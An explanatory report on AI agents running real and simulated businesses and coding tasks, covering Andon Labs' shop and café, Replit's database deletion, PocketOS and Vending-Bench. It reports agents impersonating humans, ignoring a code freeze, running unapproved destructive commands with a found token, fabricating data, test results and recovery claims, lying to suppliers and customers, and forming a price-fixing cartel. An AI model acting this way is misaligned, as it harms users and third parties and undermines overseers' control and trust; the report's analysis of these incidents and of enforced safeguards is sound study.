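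Luna got the shop ready for its opening but forgot to schedule staff, SFist (2026) reported. Accounts differ on which day this affected; Claw Times, relaying Business Insider, says it was the day after the opening. Luna also ordered far too many scented candles, as described in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Two weeks after the opening, The Star reported that it still could not stop ordering them. Luna also told NBC News that the shop sold tea, which it did not, and later retracted the claim by email, according to Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’*. Claudius had produced similar confabulations a year earlier, although this time the agent corrected the error.

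The shop's finances were poor from the start. By late April it had lost about $13,000, and Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even. Slightly later figures in Observer, also from Luna, put monthly costs at about $14,300 and monthly revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, or roughly $200 to $270 a day. At that rate the shop loses $6,300 to $8,300 a month, so even the full $100,000 would last only 12 to 16 months of a 36-month lease.

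Less than two weeks after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders told KTVU was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reported that the shop had still not made a profit four months after opening. Backlund told Observer that he hoped to keep Luna running for the whole lease and to try new models as companies released them. He also thought Luna had done well at setting prices and handling logistics. The losses don't show whether he was right, because a well-run shop can fail if few people want what it sells.

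### How Luna came to recommend a dismissal

On 14 August, Andon Labs announced in a blog post that Luna had decided to fire an employee, to its knowledge the first time an AI boss had done so. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company admitting that this was a single event and that "we had to remind her to act".

Luna had written an employee handbook six days before hiring. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising The Decoder's article on the case, the handbook set a formal warning for three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and dismissal for further ones. On one shift that the employee worked alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the rest pass.

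Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, describes two problems besides lateness. The employee asked to go out for snacks with the company card, and Luna agreed and then changed its mind, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee announced a trip to the store when nobody else was there to watch the shop, and Luna wrote back "STOP".

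Over several months, Luna gave the employee escalating warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action over the employee's contract. Andon Labs says this was because the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. Andon Labs staff eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended parting ways, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

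Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that after rereading the handbook, Luna first recommended a formal warning. An Andon Labs employee told Luna that previous warnings had been issued, and Luna agreed to dismissal after more prompting.

Luna's first recommendation was what the handbook prescribed for a worker with no warnings on file, though it might also look like the old reluctance to upset anyone. Once Luna learned of the earlier warnings, it recommended dismissal, which also followed the handbook. If this account is right, Luna had lost track of both its warnings and its policy, and the people who reminded it of them supplied most of the grounds for the decision.

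The lost handbook is also a clearer case of forgetting than Claudius's return to discounts. Luna found the policy when somebody told it to look, so the text was presumably still in its stored notes. But Luna no longer consulted the policy day to day, and nothing prompted Luna to retrieve it. The incomplete records probably mattered less. The 17 late arrivals come to about four every 30 days if spread evenly over the four months between the opening and the announcement, so the employee had probably passed Luna's own threshold for a warning within weeks.

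This kind of forgetting gets worse as a project ages, since a manager cannot lose track of a policy it has just written. A scheduled instruction to compare the attendance record with the handbook every Friday would probably fix it, though stronger reasoning might not. Anthropic had reached much the same conclusion about pricing in its own office. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs considers the lapse typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions well but are poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and at acting without a prompt.

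Stan names Sonnet 4.6 as the model that made the recommendation, while TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have switched models in the meantime, as Backlund had said it would. If it did, Luna was running on a different model when it recommended dismissal than when it tolerated the lateness, which might explain some of the change.

Little of this suggests a ruthless AI. According to Stan, Petersson thinks a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. Luna did, however, propose a replacement rather quickly, recommending a candidate who had missed the first scheduled interview and was possibly underqualified. Petersson told *Inc.* that he worries about the future because companies are increasingly training models to be more ruthless and to follow goals.

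A colleague of the dismissed worker was not upset. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had, partly because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". He was more bothered by Luna's failure to run the shop profitably.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a second business, a café in Stockholm's Vasastan district that an agent called Mona has run since 18 April, according to Business Today (2026). Mona uses Google's Gemini, so the café gives some idea of whether the problems are specific to Claude. Mona hired two baristas and messages them on Slack.

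In the first week, Mona, the AI running a cafe in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It suggested using the high-speed oven until the baristas explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed Mona's stranger purchases to customers on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame", according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

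These errors have little to do with how long the agent had been running, since most came in the first week. The agent failed to match its orders to the particular kitchen. The baristas caught the errors because they worked in that kitchen, but only after the goods had arrived.

Mona's application for an alcohol licence is more troubling. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee because, Observer reports, it believed officials would give a human priority over an AI. Luna had given a similar reason for not telling job applicants that it was an AI. In both cases the agent expected honesty to interfere with its task and misled somebody outside the experiment. That is different from a slip about tea, and a scheduled checklist would not obviously prevent it.

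The café took in about 10,000 kronor ($1,068) in its first week. By May it had sales of more than $5,700, but less than $5,000 remained of an initial budget of more than $21,000, according to TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee*. Much of the money had gone on setting up. Sweden's labour protection authorities inspected the café, and Petersson told Fortune that it passed.

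### Publicity and evidence

Barmann sees no clear purpose in Andon Market beyond marketing the company behind it, and jokes that by writing about it he is doing what the company wants. He has a point, because a story about an AI boss advertises Andon Labs' testing business whether the boss does well or badly. The company works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and its founders never expected the shop to be lucrative. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on its investor's website, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage", and news reports of an AI that hires and fires people help spread that message.

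Andon Labs replies that it does not want to build a chain of AI-run shops. It believes such businesses are coming anyway, and would rather run the first ones itself while monitoring every interaction. Backlund told Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) that the goal is to understand how models behave in situations he expects to become common. The agent, Luna, also replies in its own name in *On Running a Real Business*, telling sceptics on the forum Hacker News that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and that if the shop fails, "it's my failure". This is weak evidence of independence, since Andon Labs signed the lease, employs the staff and pays for the losses.

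The worker who spoke to Pirate Wires independently confirmed the dismissal, and a publicity motive doesn't mean that the other events were invented. But publicity affects which events the public hears about, and exploding eggs get more attention than a correct order for milk. Backlund himself complains that a focus on failures hides how capable the agents are. Publicity probably inflates sales too, because some customers come only out of curiosity about the AI, according to Luna's post. If so, a shop earning about half of what it needs is doing even worse than it appears.

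The experimenters' interest matters most for the dismissal, because Andon Labs wanted to study termination, which it considers one of the most sensitive parts of the relationship between AI and workers. Its staff asked Luna whether the employee was still "a good fit", pointed it to the policy and told it about the warnings. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, the company says it steps in only when a decision would be illegal or unethical, and tolerating a late employee is neither. An assistant that tries to please its owner could easily take the staff's question as a hint to recommend dismissal. Andon Labs could test this by asking copies of Luna the same question about an employee with a good record and counting how many recommend dismissal.

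One sceptic on Hacker News asked for logs separating human decisions from Luna's. Luna's post gives examples of its own decisions, such as approving orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards and reporting a broken checkout tool, but no logs. Such logs would also be the best measure of whether these shops are becoming reliable, because both profits and anecdotes depend on how often somebody at Andon Labs steps in. If weekly interventions fell while the agent's duties stayed the same, that would show the agent was becoming more reliable.

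## How did Replit's agent come to delete a live database, and has it happened since?

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin began what NDTV describes as a 12-day coding experiment with Replit's agent, and posted about it on X as he went. Lemkin is an investor who founded SaaStr, an online community and events business for software entrepreneurs. The agent could change his app's database without a person stepping in, unlike at the office shops, where nobody got a MacBook for $5 because a person still had to place the order. On the ninth day, Lemkin found the database empty.

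Replit sells its service largely to people who cannot program. The user describes an app in plain English, and the agent writes the code, tests it and puts it online. This is known as vibe coding. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Lemkin's agent ran on a combination of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The shop agent that agreed to sell a Cybertruck for $1 also ran on Sonnet 4.

### Nine days to an empty database

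The trial began on 10 July, since TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* puts day 4 on 13 July and day 8 on 17 July. Lemkin built a prototype in a few hours and wrote on his blog that clicking "Deploy" was a "pure dopamine hit", according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). He gave himself 30 days to produce a working app. He later explained in SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* that the app was to be a matchmaking service for founders and executives, built on SaaStr's own contacts.

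Gil writes in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by day 4 the agent was overwriting the app on its own initiative to fix bugs. It produced fake reports, filled the system with made-up people, and started to overwrite the company's real database with fake entries. It also built a second, fake algorithm that made the app appear to work.

Lemkin kept using Replit, and on day 7 he called it the most addictive app he had used since childhood, in a post that Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* dates to 16 July. He had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, plus more than $200 the day before, and expected to spend about $8,000 a month at that rate. He wrote that he wasn't even mad about it. The same day, the agent wrote that it had been "lazy and deceptive" and apologised for doing something he had explicitly told it not to do.

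On day 8, he complained that the agent had been lying all day. He wrote that it had covered up bugs with fake data and reports and, worst of all, had lied about a unit test, an automatic check on one small piece of code. He had it write an apology email and found lies or half-truths in that too. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* describes him as still positive at the end of the day, because he liked how the agent responded to ideas and how well it wrote.

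By then Lemkin had told the agent to stop changing the code. When he returned, the agent told him that the system had worked when he last logged in but the database now appeared empty. He wrote on X that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted it between sessions. When he questioned the agent, it admitted that it had run a command without permission and destroyed all the production data. Gil puts the deletion on day 8, while Tom's Hardware says Lemkin discovered it on day 9. Both can be right if the data disappeared late on 17 July or overnight.

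The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. Replit has a rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier checkpoint, but the agent said it had destroyed every version and that rollback did not cover databases anyway. Lemkin tried the function the next day and it worked. Some reports credit him with the recovery and others credit Replit, but these accounts are consistent because he used Replit's own tool.

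He went back to work on the app. He then posted (on 20 July, according to The Register) that nobody could enforce a code freeze in a tool like Replit. Seconds later, the agent broke the freeze again in response to his first message of the day. He also found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database.

### What rests on the agent's word

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, responded on X on 20 July, writing that a Replit agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and calling this unacceptable. His statement confirms the deletion, because he had access to Replit's systems and no reason to invent a failure by his own product. Lemkin's screenshots are weaker evidence because they show what the agent wrote, much of which cannot be checked.

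| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted production data | Masad's public statement |
| Testing and live use shared one database | Lemkin's company, and Masad's promise to separate the two |
| A freeze was in force | Lemkin, and the agent's messages |
| The data came back | Lemkin, and Masad's statement that Replit had backups |
| The loss was 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies | The agent's message, which Lemkin's company repeats |
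| A particular command caused the loss | The agent only |
| The database already looked empty beforehand | The agent only |
| The agent panicked | The agent only |

Tom's Hardware traces the widely repeated figures for the loss to the agent's own confession, which gives the second as "1,196+". They may well be right, since SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the account from Lemkin's company, uses the same numbers and was published after the company had recovered its data. But the agent also said that it had destroyed "months of work", when the project was nine days old.

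80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes messages in which the agent confesses to running "db:push" through Drizzle, a tool that alters a database's structure to match an app's code. The agent wrote that it thought this was safe because Drizzle had reported "No changes detected", but also that it ran the command because the database already appeared empty. If both statements are true, this command did not empty the database, since the records were already gone and Drizzle had found nothing to alter. An earlier command would have to be responsible.

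Another possibility is that the agent mistook an empty query result for an empty database and then wiped a full one. A query can return nothing because of a faulty filter or a broken connection, even when all the records are still there. This fits SaaStr's account, in which the agent saw empty queries and then ran destructive commands, but it is hard to reconcile with a tool that found no changes to make.

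Accounts of the timing seem to conflict. According to a Fast Company article quoted in the University of Alicante blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin returned after the freeze to find the records gone. But the agent wrote that he had immediately told it "No" and "Stop" but that it was already too late, so he was apparently at the keyboard when it ran the command. Perhaps the records vanished first and the agent ran Drizzle later, in front of him. A dated log of database commands would show the order of events. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his full prompts or the whole sequence of events. Masad promised a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened.

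### Why "I panicked" explains nothing

Many reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had panicked, which it gave afterwards when Lemkin questioned it. A language model asked why it did something writes a plausible continuation of the conversation, and this conversation contained a missing database, a broken code freeze and a furious owner. People who have made such a mistake often say they panicked, and the model learned from what people write. A reader made much the same point in a comment under the Tom's Hardware article.

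The agent's statement about which command it ran might be accurate, because it could reread its earlier commands and their results if they were still in its context window. It had no comparable record of the process inside the model that led to the command, so an investigator can't rely on "I panicked" as a memory, just as Claudius's story about a meeting with security was not a memory of a meeting.

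Lemkin's questions also suggested some of the agent's answers. He asked whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, and it agreed on every point. When he asked it to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, it answered 95. Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) quotes him as saying that the agent "finally admitted it lied on purpose". But agreeing with an accusation after long questioning does not show that an agent had a purpose.

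The word "panicked" fairly describes what the agent did, since a person in a panic might also run an unapproved command on a live database after a surprising result. But it doesn't explain why the agent did it. Finding out would take repeated reruns, as with Claudius's claim to be human, in this case with and without the empty queries.

Human retellings of the incident have also changed over time. In the later workshop on vibe coding, Lemkin's company presents a version of the message that opens with "JFC" and an expletive, and calls it "the exact message". The messages quoted at the time contain no such language, but Lemkin's own post about the successful rollback ends with "JFC".

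### The 4,000 people who did not exist

Accounts of the incident usually put one detail in the wrong order. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) says that the agent deleted the database and then tried to hide this by inventing reports and user data. Cybernews's headline also groups the wiped database with 4,000 invented users and lies told to hide what the agent had done. Both give the impression that the agent destroyed real records and then replaced them with fake ones.

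The evidence suggests that the agent did not invent the 4,000 people to hide the deletion. Gil says the agent was inventing people by day 4, at least four days before the deletion. Lemkin's complaint about fake data and fake reports dates from day 8 and concerns bugs in the app. The figure of 4,000 comes from a video he posted on LinkedIn, and The Register lists the fake records among the agent's "other errors", separately from the deletion. These sources don't establish when the agent made those 4,000 records. But when the data went missing, the agent told Lemkin that the database appeared empty, which would be strange if it had filled the database with fake people to hide the loss.

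The invented people were probably the same kind of fabrication as the fake algorithm and the fake test results, since all three made an unfinished app look finished. A programmer may fill an app with sample data for innocent reasons, and an agent trained on programmers' work will do the same. This becomes deception when the agent presents the data as real or adds it after the user has forbidden it, and Lemkin says both happened.

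Lemkin also says he told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to do it, but reports differ on what "it" was. SaaStr connects the warnings to the code freeze, while The Register places the quotation directly after describing the fictional people. The warnings are often retold as being about deleting the database, but no source has Lemkin saying that.

Two possible acts of concealment remain from the deletion itself. One is the agent's first message, in which it wrote that something had "happened between then and now that cleared the data". Lemkin later complained, on the podcast that SaaStr summarises, that the agent had used the passive voice with him. The message is suspicious if the agent could see its own destructive command when writing it; otherwise it was just a poor diagnosis.

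The other is the false claim about recovery. Masad says the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", and SaaStr accepts this explanation. Replit's public documentation stated that a rollback would reverse database changes, but the agent apparently could not look this up. It still said confidently that it had destroyed every version. This was confabulation, and it could have done more lasting damage than the deletion did, because a user who believed it might not have tried the rollback. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

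### A freeze made of words

Professional programmers usually keep separate databases for test data and live data. They can damage the test database without much consequence, but few people or programs may alter the live one. An app on Replit used a single database for both, so any command that the agent ran while testing could reach the real contacts. Lemkin knew the usual practice and had assumed that Replit followed it. He later said that using a single database made such tools fast and was "magic when you start".

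The freeze was a sentence in replit.md, a file of standing instructions, telling the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. An instruction like this works only if the model follows it. Software outside the model enforces access permissions by checking each action and blocking any the agent isn't allowed to take. If the agent's login can read a database but not alter it, a delete command fails regardless of what the model intends or remembers.

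Even if the agent has only a small chance of ignoring the freeze at each step, the chance that it does so at least once grows over a long run. Eleven warnings in capitals may lower the chance at each step without removing it. If the agent's login cannot write to the database, the agent cannot delete it by that route, however long the run lasts.

Replit's main change was of this second kind. Masad announced that Replit had begun giving each app separate databases for development and live use. According to SaaStr, the agent can reach only the development database by default, and Replit would move existing apps to this setup automatically. If this had been in place a week earlier, the agent could have run the same command and destroyed only test data.

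The other changes rely more on the agent or the user. Replit gave the agent access to its internal documentation so that it would have information about rollbacks. This should improve the agent's answers but doesn't guarantee that they will be correct. The company also promised easier restoration. SaaStr describes this as extending rollback to database states, but the documentation quoted by The Stack suggests that rollback already covered them. Masad also said that Replit was working on a planning and chat mode in which the agent could not change the code. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted that it would enforce a freeze, presumably because the protection ends as soon as the user asks the agent to build something again.

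The Stack called "production" a grand word for a hastily built pet project and suggested that Lemkin should have read the manual. The criticism is partly fair. Lemkin later admitted that the app was never fit for release, and he accepted what the agent told him about the rollback when the answer was in the quick-start guide. But Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding", and its intended users would not know to ask how many databases they had. Masad did not use these criticisms of Lemkin to excuse Replit.

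Lemkin kept using the product. His company says it went on to build five working apps without a developer. It advises testing everything independently and expecting to roll back at least once a day during active development.

### An inbox and a nine-second call

Agents have continued to delete users' data. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. She wrote on X that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it.

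She said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the summary left out her instruction to wait. This is plausible because it accounts for why the same instruction worked on a small inbox and failed on a large one, and Anthropic's engineers had warned about this kind of loss. But it is her inference, and confirming it would require checking whether the instruction appears in the summary the agent was working from.

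When she reminded the agent of the rule, it replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it. This appears to contradict her, but it is no better as evidence than "I panicked". Her reminder had just put the rule back into the agent's context, so the agent would have "remembered" it whether or not the summary had kept it.

Compaction also cannot explain why the deletions continued after Yue sent new orders to stop. She sent them while the deletions were under way, before any summary could have dropped them. The scaffold may have held the orders until the model finished a batch of work, or the model may have received them and carried on. In either case, she had no stop button that worked without the model's cooperation.

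In April 2026, a coding agent erased the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. It did so with a single call to the company's hosting provider, Railway, which took nine seconds. The deletion involved no forgetting. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6.

Accounts of the task differ, mostly because they describe different moments. Crane had the agent doing routine work in a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the service. During that work, the agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials, which it had not been assigned to fix, and decided to resolve it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token that it had found in an unrelated file. The token was created for managing web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting volumes.

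The reports on recovery also come from different days. Crane at first believed that the backups had been deleted along with the volume and that the newest usable copy was three months old. Early reports of a permanent loss reflected what the company knew at the time, but Railway later restored the data.

PocketOS already had the separation that Replit introduced after Lemkin's trial, with the agent working in staging and the live data kept elsewhere. The separation failed because a key to the live system was left where the agent could read it. Separate databases protect live data only if every credential the agent can reach is also limited.

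Such reports have continued with newer models. Users described file deletions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and news outlets reported on a deleted television edit that October.

### Did any of this need a long run?

The PocketOS deletion plainly did not depend on how long the agent had been running. It required a token with too many permissions and an obstacle that made deletion look like a solution, and both could have been present in the agent's first minute. Crane would have learned little from a month without incident, except that the agent had not yet met that obstacle while it had access to that token.

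If Yue's explanation is right, the failure in her case depended on how much text had built up rather than on how long the agent had run. A big inbox can supply enough text to trigger compaction in one sitting, and an agent that had tended a small inbox for a year might never have reached that point. An enforced rule, such as a mail login that could read and label messages but not delete them, would still have applied after any summary.

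Lemkin's case is the hardest to classify. He came to believe that the agent got worse within a conversation, trying the first time he asked for something, starting to cheat the second time and making things up the third. He advises opening a new window after three requests. That would be fast drift, but it is one user's impression from a bad week, and he may have asked three times mainly for the things that were hardest to do. The evidence against drift includes the breach on 20 July, when the agent broke the freeze at his first message of the day, and the fabrications, which were well under way by day 4. It seems more likely that the agent disregarded instructions at a fairly steady rate, and that its access turned one such lapse into a disaster.

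A lapse could do more damage by the end of the nine days than at the start. On the first morning, the database held little that anyone would miss, but by the second week it held records of more than a thousand executives. The agent's access stayed the same, and nobody restricted it as the data became worth protecting.

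## What do repeated simulations of a business show?

Researchers can rerun a simulation as often as their budget allows to see whether an agent behaves the same way each time, which isn't possible with a real deployment like the nine days in which Replit's agent deleted a database. Andon Labs did this with a simulated vending machine in February 2025, about a month before Claudius opened for business.

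### A vending machine made of software

Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) gave each model $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots, and charged it $2 a day. The model had to find wholesalers through a web search, email them an order, wait a few days for delivery, set prices and collect the cash. For physical work, it sent written instructions to a second agent, which stood in for a human helper. Each of these jobs is easy, and *Vending-Bench* tested whether a model could keep doing them for months.

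GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the wholesalers' replies, using real information about each company. A formula calculated daily sales from each product's price, the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety on offer, and added random noise. Two runs of the same model could therefore diverge because of variation in its own outputs or in the simulated environment.

The agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save anything older in a scratchpad or in two searchable databases. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, which took 5 to 10 hours of real time and usually about 25 million tokens. It ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, counting unsold stock at cost. Each model had five runs, and one person played for five hours as a comparison.

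These models are now obsolete, so their scores are useful mainly for showing how much results varied between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average of $2,217.93, well above the human's $844.05, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Its net worth grew in only three of the five runs. The other two must have ended with $500 or less, so the three successes averaged about $3,375. Someone who watched only one run might have concluded that Sonnet was far better than a person at this job, or that it couldn't sell anything. Gemini 1.5 Flash was even more erratic, with one successful run and four that failed within days.

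Five runs give a better estimate of the failure rate than one, but the estimate is still rough. Two failures in five runs are statistically compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 5% and 85%.

### From a late delivery to the FBI

Most of the derailed runs started with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an order's expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told its helper to stock the machine. Sometimes the goods came later in the day, so the helper reported an error. The agent only had to wait or check the inventory again.

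In Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, it did neither. It had also misread the rules and thought ten days without sales would end the business. It searched the web for emergency contacts, wrote to an executive team that did not exist about a "critical system failure", and announced that it was closing the business. The $2 fee kept being charged to its account. Sonnet believed it had closed the business, so it took the charges for theft and reported them to the FBI as a cyber crime.

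The scaffold sent an automatic message telling Sonnet to continue its mission. Sonnet refused, saying the business was dead and the FBI now had its assets. Its replies turned into entries in an imaginary crime database, and then into a notice from the universe declaring the business "metaphysically impossible". Its last reply was empty. By its own count, it had lost $24 and still had $476, or 95% of its starting money.

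Each step makes some sense if the previous one was right. A person who had really closed a business and was still paying fees might well complain to the authorities. Claudius had similarly supported its invented Sarah with an invented contract signing.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, paid a supplier $272.50, checked its inventory once before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. The supplier had sent the goods, but Haiku emailed it every day, at first giving 30 days' notice of legal action and later giving one second. It demanded $30,926.50, nearly all of it for the destruction of its business, and later raised its damages estimate to $54,520.50. The daily fee used up Haiku's funds while it planned a "thermonuclear" filing in small claims court.

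Haiku's demands are good evidence of drift because they grew harsher while the facts stayed the same. The misreading that triggered them could happen at any delivery, without any gradual build-up, so an agent that placed more orders had more chances to make it.

Some failures had little to do with false beliefs. In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini began typing the names of its tools as ordinary text, which did nothing, and continued for about 1,300 messages. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure, and more than 700 messages later was producing text that begged for something to do and asked whether it was trapped in a digital prison. It then started narrating its own story in the third person, worked out from the date on an old email that its goods had arrived, and resumed selling them.

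### Did the agents break down when their memory filled up?

An obvious suspect was the growing amount of text. Backlund and Petersson therefore compared the day on which each model's 30,000-token memory filled up with the day on which it stopped making sales. These are averages over each model's runs:

| Model | Days until sales stopped | Days until memory was full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
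| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers rightly conclude that growing input cannot be the only cause of the breakdowns. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its input stopped growing, and Haiku failed long before its memory was full. The models could also accept at least 100,000 tokens, so 30,000 was well within their limits.

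The correlation is fragile, however, because leaving out Gemini 2.0 Pro raises it to 0.81 for the other eight models. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are identical for both net worth and sales, as they would be if its figures came from a single run. Even a correlation of 0.81 would not show that a full memory causes breakdowns. A model that writes little on each simulated day takes longer both to fill its memory and to use up its 2,000 messages, so the two numbers would tend to rise together anyway.

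The comparison also can't rule out forgetting, since an agent whose memory has filled up might well break down weeks later, when it needs something that has dropped out. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read any of them back. The paper's abstract suggests that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits", but the data don't fully support this. It is probably true of the run that ended with the FBI, because that run went wrong within 18 days and Sonnet's memory usually took 51 days to fill.

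In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini agents had memories of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, and those with more memory did worse. The extra text seems to have hurt performance somewhat, which agrees with Backlund's later remark about very full context windows.

### A simulated year

Andon Labs has since replaced the test with *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent still starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, but it now runs the business for a full year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Its score is its bank balance at the end. The company added problems it had met with its real vending machines. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or switch the goods, trusted suppliers may go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. In a version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can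 email and trade with each other.

In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average of $15,514.70, about 31 times its starting money. Andon Labs says the best models now use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and show no sign of getting worse. In the 2025 test, every model was using its tools much less after about 120 days.

Newer models do not always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, less than the $11,182 for the older Opus 5 and the $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

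Andon Labs normally does only five or six runs. A simulated year of trading with Astra costs $810 in fees, so a hundred runs would cost $81,000. The *Vending-Bench 2* page on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, takes its results from Andon Labs' ranking, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

*AutoVend* (2026), a more recent vending test, argues that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. This is a serious weakness when the result is a sum of money, because an agent can profit by buying well or by cheating its suppliers.

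### How Claude Opus 4.6 made its money

Claude Opus 4.6 set a record on Vending-Bench 2 when Anthropic released it in February 2026. It averaged $8,017.59, compared with $5,478.16 for the previous best model, Gemini 3 Pro. It was instructed to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance" (Manthorpe, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Andon Labs read the model's messages and reasoning and reported that it "took concerning actions more often than prior models" (quoted in Inc.).

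Some of these actions cost customers small sums. Opus 4.6 offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided against it. It also told a customer that it had processed a refund when it had not, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. In its year-end review, it listed "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had saved it hundreds of dollars.

The model lied to suppliers for larger gains. According to Claude World's summary of Andon Labs' report, it got a 40% discount by telling one supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. It had been buying from competitors too, and it placed only one more order with the supplier afterwards. It also cited rival quotes of 50 to 80 cents for crisps, but no such quotes appeared in the simulation.

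In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a price-fixing cartel. The price of bottled water rose to $3, and the model congratulated itself on its successful "pricing coordination". Radio Royal reports that when a rival ran short of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised the price of its own by 75%. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the model also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later.

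Charging more for scarce chocolate is unfriendly but normal business. But fixing prices with competitors is illegal in the United States, and most shop assistants would get into trouble for lying about a refund.

### Mistakes and lies

Haiku accused an honest supplier of theft because it did not know what was in its own storeroom. Opus 4.6 knew how much it had bought and from whom, but told its supplier otherwise. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge quoted in Futurism, thinks models have gone from a "slightly dreamy, confused state" to a good grasp of their situation.

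Both models sent false statements to suppliers, so an outsider who saw only the emails could not always tell the difference. Andon Labs therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The first test can count a mistake as a lie, because a model can overlook something in a long context. But misremembering cannot explain the prices Opus 5.5 gave a new supplier on day 200 of one run. It multiplied each price it had paid its old supplier by about 0.79 and said the old supplier had charged the lower amounts. It also claimed to have dealt with the old supplier for months, when it had been about three weeks.

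In another run, Opus 5.5 lied to a supplier on day 6. It was paying $1.35 per soda, and its current supplier had refused its request for $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. This kind of lie evidently doesn't need a long run, but memory can make misconduct last, because an agent that rereads a dishonest policy in its notes every week no longer has to decide each time whether to be dishonest. xAI's Grok 4.7, for example, wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments as a matter of policy.

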